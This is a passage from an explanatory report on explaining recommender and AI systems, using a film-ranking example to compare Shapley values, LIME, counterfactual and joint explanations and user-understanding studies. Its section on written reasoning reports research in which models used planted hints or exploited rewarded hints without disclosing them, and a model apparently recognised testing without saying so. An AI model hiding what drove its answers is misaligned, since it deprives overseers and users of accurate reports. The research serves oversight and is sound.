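Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that divide a prediction into a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy a particular set of conditions. One condition is that the contributions plus the baseline equal the prediction. Another is that if the model changes so that a factor adds more to the score, whatever the other inputs are, that factor's contribution must not fall. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case, also gives each factor a contribution, but its usual settings can violate either condition.

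The proof does not determine which films to use for the average. *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a penguin is female. Body weight becomes the main reason for the prediction when one penguin is compared with its own species instead of with all penguins. Suppose the service compares film B only with films whose studios have bought the full placement, and that these films also average 0.5 on the other two inputs. Promotion then contributes 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0, and genre, at 0.10, is the main reason again, although B's inputs and score have not changed. A service that wanted to keep the payment out of its explanations could choose this comparison.

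### Why film B came before film A

Neither the terms of B's score nor its Shapley values show directly why B beat film A. Showing that requires a contrastive explanation, which compares what happened with an alternative. In *Is explanation the cure?*, a dissertation on explaining recommender systems, Wang (2026) phrases the user's question as "Why am I seeing this recommendation and not something else?" Delarue and colleagues cite Miller's argument that good explanations are contrastive.

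For the film formula, the service can subtract A's terms from B's. Genre gives 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10, similar users give 0.15 − 0.18 = −0.03, and promotion gives 0.20 − 0 = +0.20. These add up to B's lead of 0.07. Genre and similar users both favour A, so promotion is the only factor that puts B ahead.

This is the same Shapley formula with film A in place of the average film. *Shapley Values* lists the ability to compare with a single case as one of the method's strengths.

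| | Genre match | Similar users | Paid promotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of B's score | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B compared with the average film | +0.10 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| B compared with film A | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.07 |

All three rows of the table are accurate, but the main reason is genre in the first and promotion in the other two because each row explains something different. The first shows what makes up B's score, the second shows what sets B apart from a typical film, and the third shows what puts it above A. A subscriber deciding whether to watch B at all may get more from the genre match, but one who wants to know whether the top-ranked film is their best choice needs the comparison with A, where genre counts against B.

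A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. With everything else unchanged, film A would rank first if film B's promotion value were below 0.65. At exactly 0.65, promotion would add 0.13 to B's score, and B would tie with A at 0.63. The subscriber might read, "Film A would be first if film B's studio had paid for less promotion." From this, the subscriber can learn that paid promotion can raise a film's rank and that it put B ahead of A tonight.

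If a learned model has no readable formula, the service can change the inputs and rerun the system until the order changes. *Shapley Values* warns against using its figures as a substitute, because a Shapley value is an average contribution and does not predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, film B's promotion contributes 0.18, but B would lose 0.20 without it.

One result usually has several counterfactuals. Film A would also rank first if B's genre match were below 0.56, or if more than about 83 per cent of similar users had liked A. The service could truthfully give the subscriber either explanation without mentioning the payment. But no improvement in A's genre match would have been enough, because even a perfect match would have given A a score of only 0.68. A subscriber who knew this would see that B's paid advantage was too large for A to overcome on genre alone.

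### General descriptions and joint explanations

All the explanations of film B so far are local, meaning they each concern one output. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. Wang gives the example "This system recommends content based on genre popularity." The film service could write "We rank films by how well they match the genres you watch, how much similar viewers liked them and how much their studios pay us."

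The developers of a system with a simple formula can write this description directly from the design. For a learned model, they may have to approximate its behaviour with a simpler model and describe the simpler model instead. Either way, the user learns the system's operating rules, or an approximation of them, but not which factor decided a particular ranking.

Jannach and colleagues suggest that a general description may be of limited use for correcting a system, while an explanation that shows the user's own data gives them something to correct. For example, a shop may recommend similar items to someone who bought a present for a friend. If it displays "Because you bought…" beside them, the customer can tell the shop to ignore that purchase. Nunes and Jannach reviewed more than 200 papers on explanations and found only seven that focused on letting users correct the system.

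A joint explanation combines a global and a local part. At the film service, it could read "Studios can pay to move their films up the list. Film B's studio has paid, and without that payment film A would be first." The first sentence is global because it applies to every ranking, and the second is local because it explains this one.

Guesmi and colleagues built a working system, RIMA, that recommends scientific papers and offers a "why" explanation and a "how" explanation side by side. It infers a researcher's interests from their own publications and takes the five strongest. It retrieves papers related to those interests, extracts key phrases and calculates how similar each paper is to the interests as a whole. The researcher sees the top ten papers with a similarity above 40 per cent. An explanation of why one paper fits the researcher's interests would not reveal that cut-off, because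 the cut-off applies to every paper, including those the researcher never sees.

### Text written by a language model

According to Ain and colleagues, services that explain recommendations in words have most often used templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for data. CourseMapper's template has gaps for a similarity percentage and a concept, which the system fills from its own calculations. A language model can write more natural and varied sentences, but the developer has to decide what information to give it and what to tell it to leave out.

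Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, tested this with a film recommender whose calculations people can interpret. The recommender represents each user as a mixture of five types of viewer, and each type has a predicted rating for every film. Suppose a user is 60 per cent one type, whose predicted rating for a film is 4.5, and 40 per cent another, whose predicted rating is 4. The user's predicted rating is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.3.

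The five types start as unnamed lists of ratings. Manderlier and colleagues gave each list, with the films' titles and genres, to the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and asked for a description of at most 100 words. One type became "The Thought Provoker", a viewer who likes dark psychological films such as *Parasite* and *Fight Club*. These descriptions are global explanations, because they help people interpret the categories the system uses for everyone.

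The researchers wrote three sets of instructions for having a language model explain individual recommendations. The version based on the recommender's model described how the recommender combines the types. The version based on history listed the titles and genres of films the user had rated highly, and the third version included both. Each explanation had to be no more than two sentences long, in an engaging tone that would interest the user in the film.

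The version based on the recommender's model started from information about how the system works, and Manderlier and colleagues describe it as the faithful one. But the instructions told the language model not to mention the mathematical method or the weights of the viewer types. One text recommended *Forrest Gump* because "it blends an epic and emotional story" with deep characters and surprising twists. A user learns nothing from this about viewer types or how much each one counted. By the definitions used here, the text reveals neither the rules nor the logic. A more capable language model might write better sentences, but under the same instructions it would still have to leave out the mechanism.

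The texts based on history compared the recommended film with films the user knew, such as *The Martian* with *Interstellar*. Manderlier and colleagues acknowledge that the recommender does not use liked films directly in this way, so these texts are justifications. Combining the two kinds of information does not produce a joint explanation in Wang's sense either, because both explain why one film might appeal to one person.

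All three sets of instructions also omit how the recommender chooses which films to show. It draws three at random from up to 20 candidates, with better odds for films with higher predicted ratings, instead of always showing the three with the highest. This raised the number of different films it recommended from 56 to 95 out of 100. Chance is therefore part of the reason a user sees one film and not another.

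Manderlier and colleagues review several other ways developers use language models. In Chat-REC, a language model helps produce both the recommendations and the explanations in a conversation. RecExplainer trains a language model to match the behaviour of a separate recommender that people cannot inspect. Researchers in this area often worry that language models will invent reasons.

In Manderlier and colleagues' experiment, 326 students and university staff each rated three film recommendations, and three of the four groups also received explanations. People who read explanations based on their history agreed more strongly that they understood broadly how the system worked and why it had recommended the film than people who read explanations based on the recommender's model. These differences were small at most. Several readers of the model-based explanations complained that the wording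 was generic or vague, and some suggested that it could apply to any film or any user.

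## Does an explanation report the system's real logic?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the output. It is plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Readers can judge plausibility themselves, but they can't judge faithfulness unless they already know the process. When the film service writes "Because you like thrillers" under film B, a subscriber who does like thrillers has no reason to doubt that the film was ranked first because of its genre.

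Researchers broadly agree on what a faithful explanation is. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes it as one that is consistent with the model's decision process. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of large language models, warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident in a model's decisions.

### Why explanations added afterwards can fail

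Atf and Lewis (2025) observe in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* that most explanation methods are post hoc and generally do not describe causes. For example, the simple model that LIME fits around one case can miss what decided that case.

Suppose the film service changed its promotion rule so that a film gets the full 0.20 if its studio has bought at least 80 per cent of the placement, and nothing otherwise. Film B's score stays at 0.70. A method like LIME changes film B's inputs slightly, records the new scores and fits a straight line to them. If it tries only promotion values between 0.9 and 1, promotion never affects the score and gets a weight of zero. The explanation would then list genre and similar users but leave out the payment that put B ahead of A. A wider range of values would reveal the payment's effect, but the straight line would show the sudden jump as a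 gradual rise.

Shapley values can also hide the payment's effect if the service compares film B only with other fully promoted films. A subscriber who does not know how the comparison was made will conclude that the payment made no difference.

A language model that receives only film titles and a list of the user's favourites has no information about how a separate recommender ranked the films, so it can only suggest a likely connection between the films and the favourites. The recommender will sometimes have used the same connection, but neither the language model nor the user has the information to identify those cases.

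A provider can also design explanations to mislead. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that even explanations that are not factual can persuade users to accept recommendations.

### Removing the factor an explanation names

A common test of faithfulness is to remove the factor that an explanation names, run the system again and measure how much the output changes. If the factor mattered, the output should change more than it does when the tester removes something else. With the original film formula, setting one input to zero for both films gives these scores:

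| Input removed | Film A | Film B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.70 | B |
| Genre match | 0.18 | 0.35 | B |
| Liking by similar users | 0.45 | 0.55 | B |
| Paid promotion | 0.63 | 0.50 | A |

The line about thrillers fails to explain the order, because B still comes first without genre match. Only removing promotion puts A first. But a tester who looked at B's score alone would reach the opposite verdict, since B loses 0.35 without genre match and only 0.20 without promotion. The tester therefore has to decide, before running the test, whether the explanation is meant to explain the order or B's score.

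*Walk the Talk?* applies the same idea to language models. It identifies the concepts in a question that most affect the model's answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions them.

Removing a factor from a learned model's input can itself distort the result. A film with no genre may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it treats real films. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticize tests that insert random words into a language model's input for this reason. They instead use pairs of real records, such as two patients who differ in at most two features.

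### Texts about recommendations

Few of the explanations that accompany recommendations closely reflect how the recommender computed them. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to training data. Developers often train a model to write explanations by having it imitate users' reviews, which give opinions of the item rather than the system's reasons for recommending it. For example, a guest may write "the pool is nice" about a hotel that the recommender ranked first for its price.

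The usual scores do not detect this, because they compare the generated text with a real review and do not depend on how the recommender made its choice. Most of the earlier studies that Sani and colleagues list used BLEU, which counts shared strings of words. In one of their examples, a real review praises the skyline view from a rooftop bar, and the generated text describes watching the sun go down from a top-floor lounge. The two mean nearly the same thing, but the BLEU score is zero. On another measure, which is meant to capture meaning, a sentence with its words scrambled scores 0.94 out of 1.

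Sani and colleagues propose FIRE, a system that bases its explanations on the recommender. A language model extracts users' needs and items' features from reviews, and the system groups them into categories. A separate model then uses these categories to predict whether the user's opinion of an item will be positive, neutral or negative. FIRE uses Shapley values to identify the categories that most influenced the prediction, and a language model turns those into a sentence, such as one linking a hotel's gym to a guest's interest in exercise.

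This connects the text to the prediction, subject to the usual limits of Shapley values. But one of Sani and colleagues' criteria for faithfulness is much weaker. It requires only that the explanation's tone fit the predicted rating, so a cheerful sentence about the wrong feature could meet it.

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) tests a system that recommends places to visit. The paper distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the recommender from its faithfulness to the consumer's own reasons for choosing a place. To test the first, the researchers remove or alter parts of the input and measure how the prediction and the explanation change. They find the results consistent with faithfulness, but caution that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and that accurate predictions do not prove the explanation is faithful.

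Manderlier and colleagues did not measure whether the film explanations they called faithful matched the recommender's calculation. They asked users to rate the texts, but users had no way to check whether the texts matched the calculation. In all three projects, the researchers built the recommender themselves. An outsider who wanted to test the explanations on a large commercial service would first need access to its system.

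### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. This text appears to show the model's internal logic. For example, a chatbot choosing between two films might write that the user enjoys thrillers and that film B is a thriller, so film B is the better choice.

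But the same neural network that computes the answer also computes each word of this reasoning, and the words may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* how Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to questions, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues tested whether answers depended on the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

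*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were also longer on average, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When the researchers rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, the models relied on the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

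Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had no clear relation to model size.

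The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

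The sixth kind of hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer. Models disclosed the two social hints least often. Those hints are the most like ordinary conversation, in which people mention what an expert thinks or what the chatbot told them yesterday.

These rates are higher than those in 2025, but they do not prove that reasoning has become more faithful. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, the model that both studies tested, rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The measured rate also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 put acknowledgement of the professor's opinion at 53.9 per cent, while a second method, which first searched for telltale words, put it at 97.3 per cent. The word search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude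 Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on that opinion.

Users often do not read the reasoning, because many services show only the final answer or put the reasoning behind a button. Young therefore searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar split. In 10,506 cases, models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning 55.4 per cent of the time, and in neither text 11.8 per cent of the time. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In either case, users who see only the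 answer are usually not told about the hint.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. It found solutions in which a model took a plainly illogical shortcut without acknowledging it. The researchers then had each model grade its own steps in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed one. The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors, but the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, which makes the result weaker evidence of awareness.

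### Explanations that help predict a model's behaviour

Mayne and colleagues doubt that tests based on planted hints or reasoning errors will stay useful, because more capable models will stop making the mistakes that the tests depend on. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. For example, if a model explains a diagnosis by the patient's age, an observer who reads the explanation should be better at predicting the model's answer for a similar patient of a different age.

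Their measure compares an observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it has a gain of 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30 per cent of the observer's errors. A negative gain would mean the explanation made the predictions worse.

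Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that an outside model cannot supply, which is a reason to ask the system itself.

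Between about 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight on and kill four men, when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved and killed the four men. In the income cases, however, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in sex or race. They were more common when the people differed in education or occupation, which are more relevant to income. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations were misleading mostly because the models had trouble describing complicated reasoning, not because they were hiding social bias.

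This is the best evidence that language models' explanations contain real information about their decisions, but it only concerns their behaviour. An explanation can help someone predict a model's next answer without describing the computation behind it. The observers were also language models, and ordinary users may get less from the same explanations.

Written reasoning may be getting less informative in the newest systems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can still help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it is incomplete. The gaps matter more to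 a user who wants to know why a chatbot recommended one film over another, because a missing factor may have decided the recommendation.

### What developers can know about a large model

Developers know much more about their models than users do, including the training data, the training goal and every weight. Even so, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leading AI companies admit they do not fully understand their systems. In it, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that developers cannot design specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it."

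Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Google DeepMind describes one aim as finding discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state, which would mean the model's explanations are unfaithful. For years, the field's most ambitious goal was to explain a network completely by breaking it into parts that people can understand and showing how those parts combine to produce its behaviour.

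Two leading teams have turned away from that goal. DeepMind's team did so in 2025 and chose to work directly on practical safety problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues. In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic runs some monitors based on such translation tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

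*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of a language model turns a list of numbers from inside the model at one moment into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to preserve information about the model's internal state.

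Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped its researchers find cases in which the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in what it wrote. They confirmed such findings with other methods, which is necessary because the training does not directly reward faithfulness. The two copies could learn to use a phrase in a way that helps rebuild the numbers but means something else to a human reader. Researchers therefore have to test the translation for faithfulness, as they would any other explanation, although it starts from better evidence than the model's own written reasoning.

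Some researchers still seek a fuller account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, after finding a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to flaws in the design of early networks and to weak research tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data.

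Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, it would remove a major obstacle, but knowing what each neuron responds to would not fully explain how billions of weights together rank one post above another. At present, developers can find some of the factors behind a large model's output and test whether those factors mattered. They cannot give a user the full logic because they do not know it themselves.

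### The case for models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can follow directly whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life. A post hoc explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the opaque one. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, the person affected cannot tell whether it is wrong in theirs.

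Rudin also denies that understandable models must be less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, a carefully built simple model often predicts as accurately as a complex one. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A few rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did, and a defendant could check them by hand.

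The usual reply is that replacing opaque models with simple ones works for data that fits in a table, such as a defendant's record, but not for posts, photographs or conversations. No one has a short list of rules that does what Phoenix or a large language model does, so a ban on opaque models would mean giving up much of what these systems can do. Lipton's objection also applies here, since even a simple type of model can grow too large to follow or depend on inputs that nobody understands. An imperfect explanation can still expose a fault. LIME, for example, might show that a diagnosis depended on an irrelevant detail.

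Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions such as loans and bail, where the data suit simple models and the person affected may need to contest the result. It also applies to recommendations to some extent. Manderlier and colleagues' film recommender describes each user as a mixture of five types of viewer. It learned from nearly four million ratings, and users generally liked its choices even without an explanation. But the researchers did not compare it with an opaque recommender, and it covered only 100 films, far fewer than a typical commercial catalogue.

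Their experiment also shows that an understandable model does not guarantee a faithful explanation, since the instructions to the language model kept the viewer types' weights out of the texts. A plain template could have included these weights, as in "You are 60 per cent like viewers who would give this film 4.5, and 40 per cent like viewers who would give it 4."

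## Do users understand a system better once it is explained?

Explanations improved people's understanding of a system in some experiments but not in others. How much people learned depended on what the explanation covered, whether they read it and how much they already knew about AI.

Users add what they learn to their mental model, the picture of a system that they build from experience and use to explain and predict what it does. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks a computer keeps typed text only after someone presses "save". This model is crude, but it lets the novice correctly predict that switching the computer off before saving will lose the work.

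A subscriber to the film service might believe that it ranks films by taste alone. That model works on most nights but fails when a studio has paid. The subscriber may not notice the failure and may instead decide that film B must suit them in some way they had not thought of. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and colleagues of software that predicted whether office workers were available. The software's users often fitted contradictory evidence into the model they already had, so a wrong first impression can last.

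### Perceived and objective understanding

Perceived understanding is how well users believe they understand a system. Objective understanding is how well they do when researchers test them on how it works. Wang observes that most earlier studies measured only one of the two.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) measured both perceived and objective understanding of a system that picks a restaurant for five friends. For perceived understanding, participants rated the statements "I understand how the model works to predict the best recommendation for the group" and "I can predict how the model will behave." For objective understanding, they did two tasks of each kind in this table, which also gives an equivalent question for the film service.

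| Task | Question about the film service | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Film C has a genre match of 0.8 and no promotion. Film D has a genre match of 0.6 and full promotion. Similar users like both equally. Which comes first? | D |
| Find a change that alters the output | Would film A overtake film B if A matched the user's genres perfectly, or if B's studio stopped paying? | If B's studio stopped paying |
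| Spot an error | The service lists film A above film B, whose studio has bought the full placement. Is that right? | No |

A subscriber who has read only "Because you like thrillers" will probably expect genre to decide the order and get all three wrong. The same subscriber could still sincerely agree with both statements from Waterschoot and colleagues.

Many studies of recommender systems measure understanding by whether users agree with a single statement, "I understood why the items were recommended to me." Users can feel they understand and agree even if they are wrong about the reason, because the statement doesn't ask what they think the reason was. Manderlier and colleagues' participants, for example, gave slightly higher ratings for understanding to explanatory texts that did not follow the recommender's method. The statement also covers only particular recommendations, not the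 system's general rules.

People overestimate their understanding of many things besides AI, a tendency Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that their participants felt they knew how bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. The paper also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI model after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Waterschoot and colleagues found a milder effect, with participants rating their own understanding lower after the six tasks than before.

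Explanations are partly responsible for this. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier work in which people found an explanation very clear but still drew inaccurate conclusions from it, and argues that what an explanation omits interacts with how people reason. The line about thrillers is easy to read, and readers will naturally take it as a complete explanation.

Higher self-ratings of understanding are weak evidence of learning. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people judged charts that explain AI outputs, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by an estimated 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26, both clearly above zero. But readers may only have felt that they had learned to interpret the charts.

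Tests also have limits because each measures a different ability. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked participants to choose the most accurate of three models after seeing explanations of them. Someone could choose correctly without being able to predict a single output. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and sorted their measures of explainability into six broad dimensions, so two studies that both report success may have measured different things.

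### When explanations add little

Waterschoot and colleagues expected explanations to improve both kinds of understanding, and text with a chart to improve them more than text alone. They found no significant effect on either kind.

Their 271 participants saw the friends' ratings of ten restaurants and the restaurant the system chose. The system used one of three rules. The first picks the restaurant with the highest total rating. "Least misery" picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest, and "approval voting" picks the one with the most ratings above 3. Suppose four friends give an Italian restaurant 5 and the fifth gives it 1, while a Thai restaurant gets 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The Italian restaurant wins on total rating, 21 to 18, and on ratings above 3, four to three. The Thai restaurant wins under least misery because its lowest rating is 3 and the Italian restaurant's is 1.

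| Share of correct answers | No explanation | Text | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Find a change that alters the output | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Spot an error | 82% | 91% | 84% |

The text group did slightly better on every task, but the overall differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Spotting errors looks easiest partly because it was a yes-or-no question, so guessing would be right half the time. The other tasks had at least four options.

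People without an explanation did well because they could see all the ratings and the group's previous restaurants, which was often enough to work out the rule. Users of commercial recommenders rarely have that much information. The explanations also gave little detail. The one for least misery said only that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, which hints at the rule without stating it.

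The rule affected participants' understanding more than the explanation did. Participants scored higher on the test with the least-misery rule than with approval voting, and felt they understood the highest-total rule better than approval voting. This gives some support to Rudin's argument for models that people can follow directly, at least where a simple rule is enough.

Some explanations may even reduce understanding. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants given counterfactual explanations understood the information from the AI less well than those given no explanation. Even so, six participants described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read.

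### How much an explanation should cover

Kulesza and colleagues asked in 2013 whether designers were right to keep explanations simple. They called an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth") and complete if it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). "Because you like thrillers" is sound, since genre did add to film B's score, but it leaves out most of the system.

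The researchers built a music recommender that found the 15 listeners most similar to each participant among about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The soundest explanations described those 100 trees. Less sound explanations described a single tree instead, which either approximated the results of the 100 trees or used only one feature of a song. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of the whole process, while the least complete showed only five listeners and left out the certainty and the overview.

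Seventeen people without a computer science background each listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers counted correct statements, subtracted incorrect ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. Participants given the soundest and most complete explanations took three of the top four scores, and most of those given medium-level explanations ended up near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and a medium level to work best.

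Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but that very unsound explanations required more mental effort and made readers trust them less. Each group had only four or five people, so the results do little more than justify larger experiments. A researcher also handed out the explanations on paper and asked about every song, so participants gave them far more attention than a subscriber choosing a film would.

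One way to make an explanation more complete is to combine a local part with a global one. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, each with 30 computer science researchers who used a recommender of scientific papers. Having both kinds of explanation seemed to help people say how the system should improve, while global explanations alone seemed better for quickly finding papers that the system had wrongly recommended or missed. These results suggest that the most complete explanation is not the best one for every task. The evidence is tentative, because much of it came from self-ratings and none of the differences in the first study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

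### Wang's film experiment

Wang's doctoral dissertation (University of Amsterdam, May 2026) contains a larger comparison, which Wang and four colleagues also published as a journal article, *When recommendations are explainable* (2026). In a laboratory, 277 people used a film recommender while a device tracked their eyes. They were divided into seven groups of about 40. Six groups received a local, global or joint explanation, either as text or as text with illustrations, and the seventh received none.

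The joint explanation had a global part, which stated that AI algorithms had compared the film's features with participants' profile data, and a local part, which stated that "this sci-fi movie has a 75% fit with your profile".

Wang found that joint explanations produced the highest perceived and objective understanding. Local and global explanations both did worse, with no evidence that either was better than the other. This fits Kulesza and colleagues' view that completeness matters, and Wang used a much larger sample and compared joint explanations directly with their parts. Wang's conclusions don't give the size of the differences between the groups.

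Even the best explanation in this experiment disclosed little. Someone who knows that a system compares films with their profile knows roughly how it works, but not which features count most. A similar explanation from the film service would leave out the payment, so a subscriber who relied on it would still expect film C to come before film D. "Highest understanding" here means only that a group ranked first of seven, not that it understood the system well.

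Trust followed a different pattern. Joint explanations in plain text produced modest but statistically significant improvements in trust in the system and attitudes towards it, but these gains disappeared when illustrations were added. Wang suggests that pictures help only when they organise the information, and otherwise give readers more to process. Participants spent about as long looking at the illustrated explanations as at the plain ones, so inattention cannot explain the loss.

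Eye tracking showed that participants looked at joint explanations for longer than at local or global ones, and people who looked longer understood more on both measures. In a statistical analysis, this extra attention accounted for part of the improvement in understanding. It did not account for trust, because people who looked longer did not necessarily trust the system more.

Part of this result could simply reflect length, since a joint explanation contains more and so takes longer to read. Wang also could not assign people to be attentive, and participants who were more interested in the system may have both looked longer and learned more. Still, people cannot learn from an explanation they have not looked at, and this may be the most common reason explanations fail outside a laboratory.

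### Explanations that go unread

Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues asked 19 non-expert users to find the explanations in recommender interfaces they already knew (*f-RecX*, *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, 2025). The users correctly identified 66 per cent of the explanations, so the researchers state that one in three goes unread. Only 5 per cent of the users fully identified the explanation on Netflix.

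The figures come from only 19 people, so 5 per cent is one person. Participants who failed to pick out an explanation in the workshop might still read it at home, where they could notice a line such as "Because you watched" without thinking of it as an explanation. The figures are best taken as a warning that many users overlook explanations, which other evidence supports. Wang cites studies in which users ignored explanations or misremembered whether they had seen one. In Radensky and colleagues' first study, 9 of the 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said they had not used the global explanation. The researchers attributed this partly to the interface, which put the local explanations behind a button under each paper but gave the global one its own sidebar.

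Al-Hazwani and colleagues also varied how explanations looked in an online study. Participants found them easiest to take in at the top left, directly above the recommendations, and in large, bold, high-contrast type. They preferred explanations of about 20 words, and nobody wanted a full paragraph.

A joint explanation can be short, so this need not conflict with the case for completeness. The film service's version takes only 24 words to explain that studios can pay for a higher place and that a payment put film B ahead of film A. It leaves out the weights and the other two factors, yet it would let a subscriber answer all three questions about the film service correctly. The designer's choice of content matters more than a small difference in length.

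### Who learns from an explanation

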